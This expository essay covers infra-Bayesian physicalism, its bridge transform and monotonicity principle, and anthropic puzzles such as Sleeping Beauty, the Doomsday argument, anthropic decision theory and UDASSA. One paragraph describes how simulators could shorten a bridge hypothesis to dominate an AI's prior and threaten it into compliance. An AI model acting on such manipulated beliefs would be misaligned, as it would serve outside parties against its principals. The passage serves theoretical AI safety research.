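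An infra-Bayesian agent can also learn about one part of the world while knowing nothing about another. AXRP discusses a stream where the even-numbered bits follow a rule and the odd-numbered bits could be anything. Suppose 60% of the even bits and 80% of the odd bits are 0, and a Bayesian agent has two hypotheses. The first correctly gives each even bit a 60% chance of being 0, but gives each odd bit a 50% chance. The second gives each even bit a 50% chance and each odd bit a 90% chance. The second predicts the whole stream better, by about 0.19 bits per pair, so after a thousand pairs the agent is practically certain that the even bits are fair. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify that 60% of the even bits are 0 and leave the odd bits unconstrained, so the odd bits can't count as evidence for or against it.

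This suits an embedded agent, which can't completely describe a world larger than itself. Its set of distributions has to include the true one, but the agent doesn't have to identify which one that is. Kosoy and Appel also wanted to handle environments that can simulate the agent and reward it for what it would do later (AXRP 2021, an earlier interview with Kosoy).

Economists call uncertainty without a definite probability Knightian, after Frank Knight. Infra-Bayesian physicalism applies it to mathematics as well as to the physical world.

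### From pairs to triples

A hypothesis in this theory covers mathematics and physics together. The mathematical part is a list of outputs, one for every program the agent might care about. For a program that multiplies 7 by 9, one such list gives 63 and another, incorrect list gives 42. Programs that never stop are also given outputs, which is harmless because nothing in the physical world could contradict them. The physical part is a complete history of the universe, which each hypothesis can describe in its own terms, such as atoms or quantum fields.

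A hypothesis $\Theta$ is an infra-Bayesian belief about pairs $(y, x)$, where $y$ is a list of outputs and $x$ is a physical history. For example, if someone runs a program on a laptop, $\Theta$ might allow only pairs in which the number on the screen matches the program's output. The distributions in $\Theta$ can have a total probability below one, and removing probability from any distribution in $\Theta$ gives another distribution in $\Theta$.

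The bridge transform turns this into a belief about triples $(y, \alpha, x)$. The new item, $\alpha$, is the set of lists that the physical history does not rule out. Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates $\alpha$ with 7 × 9. If every list in $\alpha$ gives the answer 63, the universe has computed 7 × 9. If one list gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing in the universe can depend on the answer, so nobody has typed 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out in their head, or laid out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

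The transform keeps a distribution over triples if it passes two tests:

1. The set $\alpha$ always contains $y$, so the physical history never rules out the true outputs.
2. Take any rule for replacing one list of outputs with another, and apply it to $y$ while leaving $\alpha$ and $x$ alone. Delete every triple whose new $y$ is no longer in $\alpha$, then ignore $\alpha$. The hypothesis $\Theta$ must allow the resulting distribution over pairs.

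The second test reflects the idea that if the physical world leaves an output open, the output could have been different without any physical change. Kosoy expressed this on AXRP as a counterfactual, saying that a universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different.

### One program and one lamp

Suppose there is only one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and the physical world consists of a lamp. In universe A, the lamp is lit if the output is 1 and dark if it is 0. In universe B, the lamp is lit whatever the output. The agent leaves the probability of each output completely open.

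Suppose the output is 1 and the lamp is lit. If the universe runs the program, $\alpha$ contains only 1. If it doesn't, $\alpha$ contains both 0 and 1. The second test gives these results:

| | Universe A | Universe B |
|---|---|---|
| The program runs: $\alpha = \{1\}$ | Possible | Possible |
| The program doesn't run: $\alpha = \{0, 1\}$ | Impossible | Possible |

To check the bottom row, we change the output from 1 to 0. Since 0 is in $\alpha$, the test keeps the triple, which leaves the pair "output 0, lamp lit". Universe B allows this pair, but universe A doesn't, because its lamp is dark whenever the output is 0. In the top row, the new output isn't in $\alpha$, so the test deletes the triple and nothing remains that could break the rules.

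The agent can therefore be certain that universe A runs the program. Universe B may or may not run it, and the transform never rules out that it does.

In an intermediate case, the lamp is lit 90% of the time when the output is 1 and 30% of the time when it is 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 for a lit lamp and 0.1 for a dark one, or 0.4 in total. The probability that the program doesn't run is therefore at most 0.4, so the probability that it runs is at least 0.6.

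### Why one distribution is not enough

If the agent instead gives each output a probability of exactly 1/2, the pairs "output 0, lamp lit" and "output 1, lamp lit" each have probability 1/2 in universe B. The lamp still doesn't depend on the program, so it should be possible that the program doesn't run.

Suppose the program has a 0.2 probability of not running, split equally between the two outputs. The test applies the rule that changes 0 to 1 and leaves 1 alone. It deletes the cases where the program ran and output 0, but keeps those where it didn't run and the output was 0. The rule moves their 0.1 to "output 1, lamp lit", which already has 0.5. The total is then 0.6, but the hypothesis allows only 0.5. Any probability of not running above zero would also exceed this limit, so the program must be running.

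This argument works for every program and any single distribution whose probabilities add up to one. For a Bayesian agent, the transform therefore implies that more or less every program is always running, so it can't distinguish a universe that contains the agent from one that doesn't. Distributions with missing probability can still include cases where the program doesn't run, but in this example those cases have a total probability of at most 1/2. A logical inductor's price of 10 cents for a digit of π would cause the same problem, since it is a single probability. If the agent instead allows every probability from 0 to 1 for the output, a total of 0.6 violates no constraint.

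An agent that is certain 2 + 2 is 4 must also conclude that every universe it considers computes 2 + 2. Whether a universe runs a computation therefore seems to depend on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel point out that the agent is part of the universe, so once it knows a fact, something physical depends on that fact. They leave open whether this makes running a computation fully objective.

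The agent also has to apply the transform to each hypothesis separately before averaging. Suppose the lamp shows the program's output in one hypothesis and the opposite of the output in another. The universe runs the program in both. But if the agent first averaged the two hypotheses with equal weight, a lit lamp would give no information about the output, and the transform would leave open the possibility that the program doesn't run.

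### The agent as one of the programs

The agent's source code is also a program that takes a history of observations and actions as input and outputs the next action. A program can obtain its own source code, as the program designed to contradict the reflective oracle did.

Suppose the input is "the room is red", and the output is 0 for raising the left hand and 1 for raising the right. In universe A, the lamp lights only if the right hand goes up, so the physical world depends on this output. Universe A therefore runs the agent's program on a red room. In this theory, that is what it means for a hypothesis to predict that the agent will see a red room, so universe A makes this prediction, unlike universe B.

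In the last section, the hypothesis that the robot saw through the wall camera needed three extra bits. In this approach, the wiring is part of the physical history. If the wall camera feeds the robot's computer, the camera's colours are the program's input, and the arm's movements depend on how the program responds to them. No further rule has to identify that computer as the robot's own.

Each hypothesis still has to link thoughts to physical events, because it has to connect programs with histories. Kosoy told AXRP that the prior should allow every possible connection and let experience narrow them down. So the theory keeps the link that a bridge hypothesis provided, but makes it part of the description of the world and treats the agent's program like any other.

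This change removes a weakness of AIXI. Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera, and every pixel goes black. For an agent whose hypotheses predict pixels, "when all the pixels are black, the laws of physics change" is only slightly longer than "the laws of physics never change", so it gets a fair amount of probability. An agent that starts from physical descriptions gives such a law almost no probability, because a covered camera is a very complicated arrangement of particles, and a law of nature that referred to it would be extremely long.

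Kosoy also hopes for some protection against deception by simulators. Intelligent beings in a simpler universe could run a simulation of an AI and record its percepts somewhere very easy to describe. If this made their bridge hypothesis 100 bits shorter than the true one, a Solomonoff-style prior would give the simulation $2^{100}$ times as much weight. They could then make the AI expect a disaster unless it did what they wanted. Without a complexity penalty for bridges, the true hypothesis no longer has this disadvantage, though such attacks remain possible.

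AIXI couldn't learn to reason this way from experience, because a physicalist hypothesis has to refer to the agent's source code. AIXI is uncomputable, so it has no finite source code.

### Choosing a policy

The agent chooses a complete policy in advance, which fixes its action for every history. It doesn't discard hypotheses as evidence comes in. To rate a policy, it keeps only the triples in which its own program's outputs agree with the policy, and finds the worst expected loss among them. A loss is a negative score, so lower is better.

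Suppose the agent gives universes A and B a weight of 1/2 each. Its loss is 0 if it sees the red room and raises its right hand, 0.5 if it sees the red room and raises its left, and 1 if no universe runs the agent.

| Policy for a red room | Loss in A | Worst loss in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the right hand | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Raise the left hand | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

The agent raises its right hand. Universe B adds the same amount to both averages, because in the worst case B doesn't contain the agent, so the policy changes nothing there. The agent therefore acts as if seeing the red room had ruled out B, although it never updated its weights.

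Kosoy and Appel apply the policy to a history only if the universe also ran the agent's program at every earlier stage of that history, and the program would have taken the actions recorded in it. Without this restriction, the agent would have to take into account what its program did when somebody ran it on a false history, with memories of things that never happened. It could then never rely on its memories, and so could never learn. Sleep doesn't violate the restriction, because the agent's next observation directly follows its last one. Kosoy and Appel also require that any computer the agent uses for experiments has given correct results so far.

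### Goals about computations

The loss can depend only on which programs the universe runs and on their outputs. AIXI's rewards are percepts, but this agent can care about someone it will never see, because that person's life is a computation the universe may be running. The agent can also keep the same goal when its theory of physics changes. To want diamonds, it picks a theory in which "diamond" has a clear meaning, such as classical chemistry, and prefers universes that run that theory's computations with a lot of diamond in them. If it later discovers quantum fields, it checks whether those fields carry out the same computations.

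The drawback is that the agent can't distinguish a diamond from a sufficiently detailed simulation of one. It also can't care whether a classical world is running on quantum physics or a quantum world is running on a classical computer. The theory can't express the goal of someone who wants a ring rather than a program that computes one. Kosoy accepts this and told AXRP that some people might even find it liberating.

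### Preferences the theory forbids

The theory also restricts which computations an agent can want. If two sets of open lists satisfy $\alpha \subseteq \alpha'$, the first leaves less open, so the universe computes at least as much. The monotonicity principle requires that

$$L(y, \alpha) \leq L(y, \alpha') \quad \text{whenever } \alpha \subseteq \alpha'$$

where $L$ is the loss. With the outputs of all programs held fixed, running more of them can never make things worse. Suppose one program is a happy life and another is the life of someone who wishes they had never been born.

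| Preference | Does the principle permit it? |
|---|---|
| The happy life over the miserable one | Yes |
| No life at all over the miserable one | No |
| The happy life alone over both lives | No |

It follows that the destruction of everything is always the worst possible outcome, and that adding a separate world full of suffering is never bad. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is worse than any life, however painful. But many people think a world containing nothing but torture would be worse than an empty one, and some would choose death over certain kinds of life.

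The principle comes from universe B, where the agent can never rule out that the program is running. Suppose the agent assigns a loss of 1 if the miserable life runs and 0 if it doesn't. The worst case is then 1 whatever the agent does, so its preference has no effect on its choices. Kosoy and Appel never exclude a program because a physical description can always turn out to be an approximation of a more detailed one, and the extra detail might run further programs. For example, an agent that knows about quantum fields can't rule out that something smaller underlies them and is computing a great deal of misery.

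Kosoy called the principle "the weirdest and most controversial, unclear thing about the whole framework" on AXRP. She and Appel had considered four responses, starting with the one they found most plausible:

- People may not be perfect physicalists, since evolution had no need to make them so.
- Something may be wrong with the mathematics.
- People may never be certain that death is the end, so they may prefer death because they give some probability to what comes after it.
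- The principle may be right, however strange it seems.

The third response seems weak when applied to people who are sure there is no afterlife and would still choose death over torture. It also doesn't explain why someone would object to suffering in a world they will never visit. About a year later, Kosoy wrote that every solution she knew of still required accepting something philosophically strange, though the theory remained her best guess about naturalized induction.

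She later developed the first response into a variant for an AI that serves a person. Each hypothesis has an extra part that identifies the person's actions and observations in the physical history, and the loss can depend on these in any way. This allows ordinary human preferences, but the extra part is a bridge hypothesis for the person, so its complexity again counts against the hypothesis.

### Removing the restriction

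In April 2025, Ogren published a version without the monotonicity principle, using mathematics that he credits to Kosoy. It starts from the same two tests, then keeps only the distributions that leave as much open as possible, along with whatever the second test requires for consistency. In universe B, it drops the case where the program runs. Under this "conservative" bridge transform, a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis requires it to. The agent can then be certain that the miserable life isn't running, so it can prefer to keep it from running.

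An agent of this kind could also object to running a program inside its own computer. If it wanted to know how someone would respond to torture, simulating that person perfectly would create the experience it wanted to avoid. It could still make a rough estimate, since only computing the exact response counts as running the person's program.

Under the new version, an agent still can't be sure of an output that nothing has computed. As Ogren puts it, a hypothesis can't include the knowledge that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something computes 7 × 9. If one program runs only when a second program outputs 0, and the second has just two possible outputs, the second must also run.

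But under the conservative version, unlike the original, an agent that narrows its hypothesis can gain possibilities as well as lose them. Ogren gives a counterexample with a single physical state and a program with two possible outputs. If the agent knows nothing about the output, the conservative transform implies that the program certainly isn't running. This turns complete ignorance of how mathematics and physics are connected into certainty that they aren't. If the agent then narrows its hypothesis to one output, the transform implies that the program certainly is running. The original transform would have allowed both possibilities from the start.

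This makes it harder to choose between the versions. The original can't express an ordinary human preference, while an agent using the conservative one can be confidently wrong about which computations the universe runs. Kosoy thinks part of the old principle survives in any case. An agent can learn that a program is running, but it can't confidently learn that one isn't, and this limits the performance anyone can guarantee for it.

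### What such an agent can learn

Ogren calls the missing link to learning theory the biggest remaining gap in the framework. The theory needs a bound on regret, which is how much worse an agent does than if it had known the truth from the start. The 2021 work proved no such bound. On AXRP, Kosoy described the simplest bounds she expected to hold. If an experiment would reveal which universe the agent is in and add almost nothing to its loss, the agent's total loss should be about the same as if it had always known. The same should hold for a computation that adds almost nothing to its loss.

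Many experiments are risky. Suppose a robot has to leave a room by one of two doors. In one possible world there is a cliff behind the left door, and in another the cliff is behind the right door. The robot can't tell beforehand which world it is in. The only way to find out is to go through a door, which may destroy the robot, so no method of learning can guarantee a good result in both worlds. Kosoy concludes that irreversible mistakes like this one make it impossible, in general, to learn about the physical universe with any guarantee.

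Mistakes in mathematics are easier to recover from. A robot that gets a multiplication wrong can do it again, and with enough computing power it can find the output of any program that stops. Kosoy has therefore sketched a theory of learning for computable mathematics alone. Her agent has three parts: a simulator that runs computational experiments, a learner that chooses the experiments and uses the results to write a program, and a controller that runs the program in the outside world. The learner succeeds if, given enough computing time, it does nearly as well as if it had known the relevant mathematics from the start.

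This would help the robot at the doors. It still couldn't find out which door was safe, but it could work out which plan was best given its prior beliefs about the physical world. It might decide, for example, to spend an hour looking for a window.

The learner has to choose some of its experiments at random. Its beliefs about programs are sets, and it prepares for the worst case in each set. If it tested programs on a fixed schedule, the worst case would be a pattern of outputs that changed exactly when it ran a test.

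Kosoy's sketch also ignores the side effects of the experiments, because an agent that worried about every side effect couldn't experiment freely. The agent's thinking has physical consequences, and the learning theory sets them aside to get its guarantee. This is reasonable when computing uses only a little electricity. But it leaves out Soares's box, which destroyed its prizes if the agent's computer got too hot, and the simulated torture victim, because the agent gives no weight to what happens in the simulator. Ogren mentions a compromise in which the agent disregards such harm only on a single trusted computer.

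## A copied agent that must work out which copy it is

Kosoy and Appel's agent considers whether the universe runs its program, and it counts two runs the same as one. Most other theories count the copies, but in different ways.

Suppose someone scans an agent, switches it off and tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, a machine builds one copy of the agent, in room 1. If it lands tails, the machine builds two copies, one in room 1 and one in room 2. Every copy wakes with the same memories, including knowledge of the whole plan, and sees an identical room. What probability should a copy give to heads?

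Alexei never has to work out which copy he is, because he is outside his game. Emmy is in the same position as the guest in the hotel with identical rooms. Her world may contain copies of her, so she could know everything about that world and still not know which part of it she is.

Such self-locating uncertainty may be much more common than the example suggests. In Hugh Everett's interpretation of quantum mechanics, reality branches, and essentially every physically possible outcome occurs in some branch. *The Case for the Everett Multiverse* (2026) says that if this is right, almost all our beliefs outside fundamental physics are about where we are among the branches.

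### One half or one third

In 2000, the philosopher Adam Elga discussed a version with a single person. Sleeping Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and wakes on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, she also wakes on Tuesday, after a drug has erased her memory of Monday. Monday corresponds to room 1 and Tuesday to room 2, and she can't tell the days apart.

Two rules give different answers, and Nick Bostrom discussed both in 2002. Under the self-sampling assumption, an agent reasons as if it were a random sample from all the observers who actually exist in some reference class, such as all humans or all copies in the experiment. Under the self-indication assumption, as Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, states it, the agent reasons as if it were a random pick from all the observers who might exist, given what it knows. (Bostrom used the name for only part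 of this rule.)

Let $n_w$ be the number of observers in world $w$ who have exactly the agent's evidence, and $N_w$ the number in the reference class. The probability of $w$ is then proportional to

$$P(w)\,\frac{n_w}{N_w} \;\text{ under self-sampling,} \qquad P(w)\,n_w \;\text{ under self-indication.}$$

If only the copies belong to the reference class, $n_w$ and $N_w$ are both 1 on heads and both 2 on tails. The results are:

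| | Heads, room 1 | Tails, room 1 | Tails, room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Self-indication | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

David Lewis defended the answer 1/2 in 2001. He argued that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake however the coin landed, so she learns nothing new by waking and should keep the probability she had.

Elga argues for 1/3 by supposing that someone tells Beauty it is Monday. She is then like anyone else predicting a fair coin, so heads and tails should be equally likely. "Monday and heads" must therefore have the same probability as "Monday and tails". She also has no reason to favour Monday over Tuesday if the coin landed tails, so all three possibilities are equally likely and each has probability 1/3. On Lewis's view, learning that it is Monday raises the probability of heads from 1/2 to (1/2)/(3/4), or 2/3, even if nobody tosses the coin until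 Monday night.

Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, adds to the Sleeping Beauty problem a Prince who sleeps in the same room, takes the same drug and wakes on both days regardless of the coin. When he wakes and finds Beauty awake too, he should give heads a probability of 1/3, because he was certain to find her awake if the coin landed tails but had only a 1/2 chance if it landed heads. Beauty has all of his information and can follow his reasoning, so it is hard to see why she should disagree with him. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) also uses an outside Prince, and finds that his answer still matches Elga's when the coin is unfair or Beauty wakes many times.

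### Self-sampling and the end of the world

Self-sampling also needs a reference class, and the choice affects the answer. For example, the class may include some people outside the experiment as well as the copies.

| Other people in the class | Probability of heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.429 |
| 8 | 0.357 |
| 98 | 0.336 |

With eight other people in the class, for instance, a member has a 1/9 chance of being a copy on heads and a 2/10 chance on tails. This lowers the probability of heads from 1/2 to 0.357, even though the coin and the rooms are the same.

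The hardest case for self-sampling is the Doomsday argument, which John Leslie attributes to the physicist Brandon Carter. In Neal's numerical version, someone thinks it equally likely that there will be $10^{11}$ humans in all, because we soon destroy ourselves, or $10^{14}$, because we colonize the galaxy. She then considers that she is roughly the 60 billionth human. Under self-sampling, the chance of having her exact place in the order is one in $10^{11}$ if humanity ends soon and one in $10^{14}$ if it doesn't. The odds therefore become 1,000 to 1 in favour of an early end, although she has learned nothing about asteroids or wars. A copy reasons in the same way when it learns that it is in room 1 and raises its probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3.

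Under self-indication, the larger future starts with a thousand times more weight because it contains a thousand times more people. That exactly cancels the shift, and she is back at even odds.

Neal thinks the Doomsday argument is absurd, mainly because its result depends on the reference class. If archaeologists found that another $10^{11}$ people had once lived in China, the argument's odds against colonizing the galaxy would fall from about 1,000 to 1 to about 500 to 1. The odds would also depend on whether descendants with computers in their brains count as human, which he regards as an ethical judgement, not a fact about the future.

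In another of Bostrom's cases, Adam and Eve, the first two humans, resolve to have children unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. The chance of a deer is one in a thousand, and if none comes there will eventually be a million humans. Under self-sampling, Adam's chance of being Adam is 1/2 if the deer comes and one in a million if it doesn't, so he should be about 99.8% sure that it will come. Self-indication leaves the chance of a deer at one in a thousand. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who defended self-indication in a series of essays in 2021, compared self-sampling's results in such cases to telekinesis.

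### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Self-indication also has an implausible consequence, shown by another of Bostrom's examples. Physicists have two theories that fit the evidence equally well, one in which the universe contains $10^{12}$ observers and one in which it contains $10^{36}$. As they prepare an experiment to decide between the theories, a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary. Self-indication weights each theory by the number of observers it contains, so the larger universe is already favoured by $10^{24}$ to 1. If the experiment then supported the smaller universe, with only a one in a million chance of such a result being misleading, the philosopher would still favour the larger universe by about $10^{18}$ to 1.

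Armstrong points out that the argument fails if each universe contains exactly one such philosopher. The philosopher is then $10^{24}$ times more likely to exist in the larger universe, but an observer there is $10^{24}$ times less likely to be him. The argument works only if the larger universe contains more people in his position, not just more people overall.

Carlsmith replies that the case is a real problem, but that self-sampling can be just as presumptuous, since Adam overrides ordinary evidence about deer by counting people who may never be born. Neal separates two versions of the case. If the theories disagree about how densely observers fill a universe of a given size, he thinks the philosopher is right, and he supports this with a companion argument like the one about the Prince. If they disagree about the size of the universe, he thinks the thought experiment is too far from anything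 we understand to refute a rule.

Neither reply removes the discomfort. For the coin, the argument from the Prince seems strong, and the extra weight for tails is only a factor of two. It is much harder to accept that the same rule could settle a question in cosmology before anyone made an observation.

### Conditioning on everything the agent remembers

Neal would drop both assumptions. Under his rule, full non-indexical conditioning, the agent takes into account everything it remembers, even details that seem irrelevant. But it treats these memories only as evidence that *someone* with them exists, not that the agent is that person.

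This usually gives the same answers as self-indication without a reference class. Beauty's two wakings will differ in small ways, such as a fly crawling up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday. Let $\epsilon$ be the tiny chance that a given waking includes exactly the details she now notices. On heads, the chance that some waking includes them is $\epsilon$. On tails there are two wakings, so the chance is almost exactly $2\epsilon$, and the probability of heads is 1/3.

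The copies in the two rooms, however, wake with exactly the same experience. Someone with that experience is certain to exist whether the coin landed heads or tails, so Neal's rule gives heads 1/2. If each copy then watches $k$ fair coin tosses in its own room, the chance that somebody sees a particular sequence is $2^{-k}$ if the original coin landed heads and $1-(1-2^{-k})^2$ if it landed tails.

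| Tosses watched | Probability of heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.400 |
| 3 | 0.348 |
| 10 | 0.333 |

These tosses are unrelated to the coin that decided the number of copies. The agent also knows in advance that its probability will fall to 0.4 after one toss, whichever way the toss lands, so it is odd for it to wait for the toss before changing its probability. Neal answers that identical experiences are arguably impossible in principle, and warns against trusting thought experiments that assume them. This is a fair point about people, whose experiences differ in small details such as a fly on the wall, but it is weaker for an agent that is a program, since two machines can run the same program on the same input.

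Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, put back the part that Neal left out. Their evidence is that an agent with these memories exists and that it was the one selected from a reference class:

$$P(\text{exists and selected}) = P(\text{exists}) \times P(\text{selected} \mid \text{exists})$$

With only the copies in the class, and $\epsilon$ for the chance that a given copy has the agent's exact memories, heads gives $\epsilon \times 1$ and tails gives $2\epsilon \times 1/2$. These are equal, so the answer is 1/2. (This again assumes that the copies' memories can differ slightly.)

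Their rule leads to much weaker conclusions about cosmology than Neal's. Suppose a universe has $N$ planets where life could arise, and nobody knows the chance of life on each to within many orders of magnitude. Brewer and colleagues calculate that, under Neal's rule, a person's existence would make her 99.9% sure that this chance is above one in a thousand. Under their rule, her existence rules out little more than universes that would probably have had no observers.

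A drawback is that the Doomsday argument returns, which Brewer and colleagues accept. One odd consequence is that the last human alive, using the same reasoning, would underestimate how many people had lived before her. They reply that any statistical method can mislead someone with sufficiently unusual data. They also argue that the reference class doesn't matter as long as it is large enough for the question. For example, a Welsh person's birth is evidence about the share of Britons who are Welsh, and widening the class to the whole world only adds a separate factor for Britain's share of the world's population.

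That works for shares of a population but seems to fail for the coin. The question concerns only the two copies, and a class containing only them gives 1/2. Adding eight people unconnected to the experiment changes the answer to 0.357 under this rule too.

### What a copy should pay for a coupon

Armstrong proposes asking what the copies should do, without settling the probability. Each copy that wakes can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The copies are identical, so if it landed tails, either both buy or neither does.

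Suppose the copies care about their total winnings. At a price of $x$, the expected total is

$$\tfrac12 \times 2(1-x) + \tfrac12 \times (-x) = 1 - \tfrac32 x$$

so they should buy at any price below 2/3 of a pound. If they care about the average winnings per copy, the two purchases on tails count only once. The expected average is

$$\tfrac12 (1-x) + \tfrac12 (-x) = \tfrac12 - x$$

and they should buy only below 50p. At 60p, buying is worth 10p to the copies that care about the total and loses 10p for those that care about the average. Someone who watched them trade might call the former thirders and the latter halfers, although they agree on every fact about the coin and the rooms.

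The calculation uses only the coin's ordinary probability, 1/2. The original agent would make the same calculation before the scan, when it would want its copies to follow the best policy. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory extends this to agents that aren't identical. He defines a self-confirming linking as a belief about how two agents' decisions relate that comes true if both hold it. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, "we will both choose the same" can be such a belief, but "we will choose differently" can't. An agent that follows the theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximizes its expected utility.

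Dai (2002) had encountered a similar issue on a mailing list. He withdrew an objection to self-sampling after realizing that he had treated the copies as separate gamblers, when their choices interact and need to be analyzed with game theory.

Selfish copies are harder to classify, because it isn't obvious what a copied agent's self-interest includes. Suppose that on heads only one of two possible individuals, Beauty or Snow White, wakes, and on tails both do. If Beauty cares only about the physical individual Beauty, she doesn't mind a loss in the world where Snow White wakes alone, so she buys at prices below 2/3. If she also identifies with whoever wakes alone, because that person would be psychologically identical to her, she buys only at prices below 1/2.

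The theory makes sense of both hard cases. A selfish philosopher gains nothing from his counterparts' winnings, so he bets on the larger universe only at even odds. One who cares about everyone's total accepts odds of $10^{24}$ to 1, because a winning bet in the larger universe pays off $10^{24}$ times. For Doomsday, Armstrong compares a coupon that pays if humanity survives with one that pays on an unrelated event of the same probability. With a probability of 1/2 and Neal's two population sizes, someone who cares about average welfare values the unrelated coupon about 500 times more. She does so because a pound raises the average more when fewer people share it, not because she predicts doom.

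The choice of reference class also becomes a question about values, because it corresponds to whose welfare the copies count. Copies that value the average welfare of themselves and eight outsiders will pay up to about 64p for the coupon. That price exactly matches the probability of tails that self-sampling gives when the reference class includes eight outsiders.

Armstrong's theory is a large advance for an agent that only needs to act, but it doesn't tell a copy what to expect when it opens the door and looks for the room number. Armstrong thinks probability is the wrong tool for such questions. A scientist who has to decide which cosmology to believe may find that view hard to accept. The theory also needs a rule for dividing gains between agents that aren't identical, which Armstrong leaves open.

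### Which combinations lose money for certain

Others have tried to settle the probability by looking for Dutch books. Suppose the copies draw on the original agent's bank account. Before the scan, a bookmaker offers the agent a bet that wins £15 on tails and loses £15 on heads. He then offers every copy a bet that wins £10 on heads and loses £10 on tails.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet before the scan | −£15 | +£15 |
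| Bets by the copies | +£10 | −£20 |
| Total | −£5 | −£5 |

A halfer who follows causal decision theory treats the other copy's choice as fixed, so she sees each bet as fair, with even odds of winning or losing £10. If offered an extra penny to bet, she takes every bet and is certain to lose money. A halfer who follows evidential decision theory expects the other copy to choose as she does, so she expects to lose £20 on tails and refuses. A causal thirder also refuses, because she thinks tails twice as likely as heads.

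Rachael Briggs (2010) made this point about Sleeping Beauty. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) reports Briggs's view that Beauty is vulnerable to this kind of Dutch book only if she is both a halfer and a causal decision theorist.

Combining 1/3 with evidential decision theory creates the opposite problem, because the agent counts the second copy twice, once in the probability and again in the payoff. Suppose the bookmaker offers every copy a bet that wins £10 on tails and loses £30 on heads. The agent values this at $\frac23 \times 20 - \frac13 \times 30$, or about £3.33, and accepts. If the original agent also took a fair bet that wins £25 on heads and loses £25 on tails, the account again loses £5 either way. The safe pairings here are therefore 1/2 with evidential decision theory and 1/3 with causal decision theory, and both lead the agent to buy the same bets.

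*Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* uses this to defend 1/2, arguing that causal decision theory doesn't suit the problem. But *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) challenges that escape with a Dutch book against evidential agents. Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, objects that all these bettors maximize expected winnings. He finds that if Beauty instead bets to maximize her long-run wealth, she escapes such Dutch books as a thirder but not as a halfer. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) starts from the policy a causal agent would have chosen in advance and asks whether some theory of self-locating belief would lead the agent to it.

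Armstrong instead concludes that these Dutch books can't test the agent's probabilities separately from its decision theory and values, because they work only if the copies share an account or care about each other's money.

### An address in bits

UDASSA does not count observers equally. Its name combines the universal distribution, which is essentially the Solomonoff prior, and the "absolute self-selection assumption". Wei Dai proposed it on the Everything List, a mailing list where Finney (2005) set out his own version in *UD + ASSA*. Paul Christiano apparently reinvented it in 2011, according to the wiki page *UDASSA*.

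The theory treats an observer's experience at a moment as a string of bits and weights it by the string's probability under the Solomonoff prior. A program that outputs the string typically describes a world and then gives the observer's address in it. Each extra bit in either part halves the weight, as it did for the robot's wall camera.

Suppose the heads world and the tails world take equally many bits to describe. The probability of heads then depends on the lengths of the addresses:

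| How a program finds the copies | Heads, room 1 | Tails, room 1 | Tails, room 2 | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy has an equally short address | 20 bits | 20 bits | 20 bits | 1/3 |
| On tails, one more bit selects the room | 20 bits | 21 bits | 21 bits | 1/2 |
| Room 2 is harder to find | 20 bits | 20 bits | 25 bits | 0.49 |

In the last row, the copy in room 2 has 1/32 of the weight of the copy in room 1. UDASSA can therefore give either the thirder or the halfer answer, depending on how the world is laid out.

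It also makes both hard cases less serious. Picking out one observer among $10^{12}$ takes about 40 bits, and one among $10^{36}$ takes about 120. The larger universe has $10^{24}$ times as many observers, but each has about $10^{24}$ times less weight, so the philosopher's argument largely disappears. If the program counts from the beginning, a human's place in the birth order takes about 36 bits to write down however many people come later, so the Doomsday argument has little force either.

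The Alignment Forum's *UDASSA* adds that UDASSA gives every observer at least a fixed fraction of the weight that any other sampling rule would, and that the fraction depends on the other rule's complexity. If the other rule took 10 bits to state, the fraction would be about 1/1024. This is the same kind of guarantee as the ten-bit limit on a Bayesian's prediction losses.

But a guarantee that is useful over a long sequence of predictions is of little help to a copy that has only one question to answer. Program lengths depend on the choice of universal machine, and another machine could easily make one address one bit longer. In the table, one bit accounts for the whole difference between 1/3 and 1/2. The weights are also uncomputable, so the agent could only estimate them.

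Dai himself abandoned the theory in favour of updateless decision theory, which, like Armstrong's theory, chooses a policy in advance. In *against UD+ASSA, part 2* (2007), he called the abandoned theory flawed but useful as a stepping stone. He worried that an AI built on it would always believe that uncomputable phenomena can't exist, whatever it observed.

UDASSA also weighs moments one at a time and has no rule for which moment follows which. If a machine copies an agent, and an hour later copies the copy, three agents then remember the original's life. UDASSA gives each of them a weight, but those weights don't determine how strongly the original, before the first copy is made, should expect to become each of them.

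### Starting from the observer

The physicist Markus Müller bases his theory on that question. In *Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2024), a dying patient has arranged for a company to scan his brain and simulate him. He asks his doctor whether he will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor replies that the only facts are that there is a human being here now and there will be a computer running a simulation later. Müller thinks the patient still has a question that physics doesn't answer.

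Giving every copy an equal chance would be an extra principle that doesn't follow from physics, and it doesn't always make sense. If a machine made infinitely many copies, each slightly less like the original than the last, equal chances could not add up to one, and it would be unclear at what point the copies stopped being the patient.

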